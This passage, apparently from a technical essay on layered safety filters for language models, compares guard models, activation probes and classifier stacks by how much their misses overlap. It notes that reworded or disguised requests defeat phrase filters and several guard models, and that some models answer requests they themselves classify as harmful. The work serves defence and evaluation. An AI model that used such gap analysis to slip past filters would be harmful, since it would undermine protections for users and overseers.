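Comparing candidate filters takes far fewer cases than proving that a joint miss rate is low. If the stack misses 60 of 3,000 test cases, the operator can run each candidate on those 60. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a filter that misses 80% of them from one that misses 40%. The 60 cases must be new to the candidate's developer. Where attackers adapt, the final test is still an attack on the enlarged stack.

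Nobody can run this test on every filter on the market, so it helps to know which differences between layers tend to make them miss different content.

### A different input

Some of the largest gains have come from giving a filter more to read. A filter that reads only the request has to predict how the model will answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 requests and answers from seven open models. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the requests drew a harmful answer from any model. Guard models trained to recognise harmful exchanges scored up to 0.885 out of 1 when they could read the answer, but between 0.05 and 0.51 when they read only the request.

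Anthropic's exchange classifier benefited from the same change. Cunningham and colleagues let the classifier that had judged requests read the answer as well, rather than training a new one.

In *JuryProbe*, a study of fact-checking, Zhou and Lin (2026) separate the effect of the input from the effect of the model. They asked three small language models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, to spot false claims made by altering a number or a name in a true one. For one kind of alteration, the average φ between the models' misses was 0.40, and all three accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent misses would predict. For the other, the figures were 0.37 and 18 times. Using models from three developers had not prevented these shared misses, but when the models also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. Content filters rarely have anything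 as reliable as that, so this is a best case.

### A different signal

On the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues also compared an activation probe with two external classifiers that read only the text, one about a third the size of the other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples. The probe's ranking of the exchanges differed more from the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's did. Blending the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks, and took less compute, than blending it with the smaller classifier. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

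The correlation in that comparison is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the cases, not how much their misses overlap. Suppose each classifier misses the five of 100 harmful exchanges that it ranks as least suspicious. If the two rankings are identical except that the bottom ten are reversed, the rank correlation is 0.998, but the classifiers share no misses. If they agree on the bottom five and order the other 95 independently, the rank correlation is about 0.14, but they miss exactly the same exchanges. The better evidence for adding the probe is that the blend stopped more attacks.

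A probe that complements an external classifier may still overlap with the protected model's own refusals, as one did in Karne's measurements on Gemma. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 methods of reading internal activity across 15 open models. They used harmful requests reworded to look harmless, and harmless ones reworded to look harmful. They allowed each method only as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced.

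One reader, applied just before the model began its answer, caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the refusals. But the readers that beat the refusals were those that closely tracked the model's own decision to refuse. This reader caught only about 18% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, which is the figure that matters when adding it behind the model. Even 18% may overstate its benefit. In an audit of 135 such answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or unusually worded refusals.

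Readers applied at the end of the request depended much less on the refusal decision, but most did no better than the refusals. A simple probe of this kind, trained on 4,000 examples, caught about 31%. Mishra and colleagues consider that disappointing for a monitor, but it could be good for a further layer. If the probe's misses were fully independent of the model's, it would also catch 31% of the requests the model answered, well above 18%. It would probably also raise more new false alarms than the other reader, whose false alarms largely fall on requests the model refuses anyway.

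### Different training data and different developers

Open guard models are trained on different material. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists some trained on collected and annotated conversations, one that adds machine translations, and others trained on examples written by a language model. It is less clear how much this variety keeps them from missing the same content. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, one kind of disguised request defeated even strong guards from different developers. The F1 scores of two of them fell to 35% and 30% on final answers. A buyer who combined those two would still have little protection against that disguise.

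The evidence on developers comes mostly from language models doing other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

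That measure does not carry over directly to filters. A filter can be wrong about a harmful request only by passing it, so two filters that both err always agree. A more useful measure is how often they err on the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average φ between two models was 0.39. Models from the same developer averaged about 0.44, barely more than other pairs, and the highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

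All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, so the formula for multiplication-equivalent layers gives about 2.6 for the nine together. Kohli's formula, which is designed for votes, gives 2.2.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports high correlations in forecasting, with values of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations are between error sizes, so they can't be used in the joint miss formula either. Still, none of these studies supports treating a second company's model as an independent layer, and Yang found the same when adding a judge from a third company to the agent stack.

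### A different kind of mechanism

In Yang's study, written rules overlapped less with language-model judges than the judges did with each other. A mechanism can also differ by not reading the content at all. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simple defences on small mock chatbots, using 60 attack templates and 300 rewordings of them. Rewording lowered a phrase filter's block rate by 15 percentage points for one type of attack and 25 for another. It did not affect limits on answer length, choice of model and request rate, because those limits do not depend on wording. They also do not detect harm, so they would not stop a single harmful request of ordinary length.

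Even the same model can add something if it does a different job. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of requests, and Mistral Large with more than half. Running such a model a second time, just to classify the request, would catch some of the harmful requests it would otherwise answer, even though the developer, training data and input are the same.

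### Combinations within and across stages

Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) directly measured many combinations of real defences. Despite the name, the filters form veto stacks. The study began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then narrowed them to five attacks and the combinations that least damaged ordinary answers. The main tests used 100 harmful aims and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The study allowed 5 to 80 attempts, depending on the attack, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer.

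The table shows the effect of adding a third filter to a pair. "Attack success left" is the average share of the undefended success rate that remained.

| Filter added | Reduction in attack success alone | Existing pair | Attack success left | Share of the remainder removed | Further loss of answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 19.2% | PromptGuard, WildGuard | 13.3% → 9.8% | 26% | 2.5 points |
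| OSS, a large guard model | 70.1% | PromptGuard, WildGuard | 13.3% → 5.8% | 56% | 0.3 points |
| GuardReasoner | 67.2% | LlamaGuard, WildGuard | 16.3% → 13.3% | 18% | 1.5 points |
| XGuard | 15.8% | LlamaGuard, WildGuard | 16.3% → 15.4% | 6% | 0.6 points |

The perplexity check, which blocks improbable wording, was weak alone but caught a larger share of what its existing pair had missed than GuardReasoner did. XGuard was about as weak and added almost nothing. OSS was both the best addition and the most accurate alone. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put the perplexity check far below GuardReasoner, but choosing the weakest filter for variety would have been worse. The perplexity check and GuardReasoner screened requests, while XGuard and OSS screened exchanges, so the pairs they were added to differ.

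Overlap explains part of this. LlamaGuard and WildGuard together left 16.3% of attack success, more than the 9.6% predicted by multiplying their separate figures. PromptGuard and the perplexity check left 30.4%, less than the predicted 37.2%, probably because they stop different attacks. Averages over several attacks do not multiply exactly, so small differences from the prediction mean little.

Filters placed at different stages were less independent than one might expect. Two filters on the request and two on the exchange left 5.4%, while multiplying the results for the two stages would give 2.9% if they were independent. Four filters on the request left slightly less, 4.6%, but reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 11.5% instead of 7.8%, so the main advantage of using both stages was that it harmed ordinary answers less. A larger stack, with five filters and a safety reminder added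 to the request, left 2.6%.

Whether moving from two filters to four is worthwhile depends on the model. On GPT-5.4-mini, PromptGuard and WildGuard cut attack success by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble misuse. Four filters split between the two stages cut attack success by 92.3% but refused 8% of the harmless prompts. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, moving from the pair to the four filters raised the reduction from 84.8% to 96.1%, with a similar rise in refusals. Luo and Han chose the attacks by their success against undefended models, so neither result covers an attacker who adapts to the filters.

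### Twenty-six antivirus engines

An older test comes from antivirus software, where many companies try to detect the same malicious programs and a customer can run several engines together. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) took 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008 and checked each one with 32 engines daily for about a month. No engine caught everything, and 21 engines each missed the hardest program at least once.

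In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) then dropped the six weakest engines and calculated what every combination of the others would have missed if any one engine could block. Of the 325 pairs, 80 missed nothing, but 131 missed at least 0.1% of the checks. The best single engine missed only 0.027%, so a pair picked at random had at least a 40% chance of doing worse than that engine alone.

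The published ranges also show that many pairs had overlapping misses. Sixteen of the 26 engines missed less than 1% of the checks, and the other ten missed between 1% and 10%. If misses were independent, any pair that includes one of the sixteen should miss less than 0.1%. Only 45 pairs include none of them, so at least 86 of the 131 pairs missed more than the product of their two miss rates.

Larger sets still did well. Just over half of the sets of three detected every program, as did every set of fifteen. A second engine also shortened the time a new program went undetected, since the customer was protected as soon as the faster company responded. These results are probably somewhat specific to the sample. About two thirds of the programs were likely variants from only 81 families, and the checking service passed samples on to all the companies, which may have made their engines more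 alike. Bishop and colleagues had no harmless files to test, so they could not tell whether a second engine was worth its false alarms.

### When one strong filter is worth more

The case against collecting diverse filters is that a single good one may beat them all. Mariaccia and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones when simply asked whether a request was harmful. The best specialised product they tested, NVIDIA's NeMo, flagged 18.9% of harmless requests, and another, Lakera, flagged 10.1%.

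Combining those two products would not have matched GPT-4 overall. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss about 5% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for GPT-4, but would refuse about 27% of harmless ones. The figure of merit is about 130 for GPT-4 and 10 for the pair. All three are old now, and some newer specialised filters are much better, but the same calculation applies to any pair of filters with high false refusal rates.

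Other results support this. At Anthropic, one exchange classifier did at least as well as separate classifiers for requests and answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, a single guard model provided nearly all the protection against one attack. In Kohli's experiments, the best judge matched or beat a majority vote of all nine judges, though this is weaker evidence against a veto stack, where filters can't outvote each other.

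The rule of valuing a layer by the share of existing misses it catches also applies to the first layer. Before any filter is in place, every harmful request gets through, so that share is the filter's catch rate. The first layer should therefore be the most accurate filter available at an acceptable false refusal rate. Overlap matters only from the second layer on. Even then, an operator should compare each added layer with an upgrade to the main filter. An upgrade that would cut the stack's misses from 2% to 0.5% is better than adding filter B, which leaves 0.8% and brings its own false refusals.
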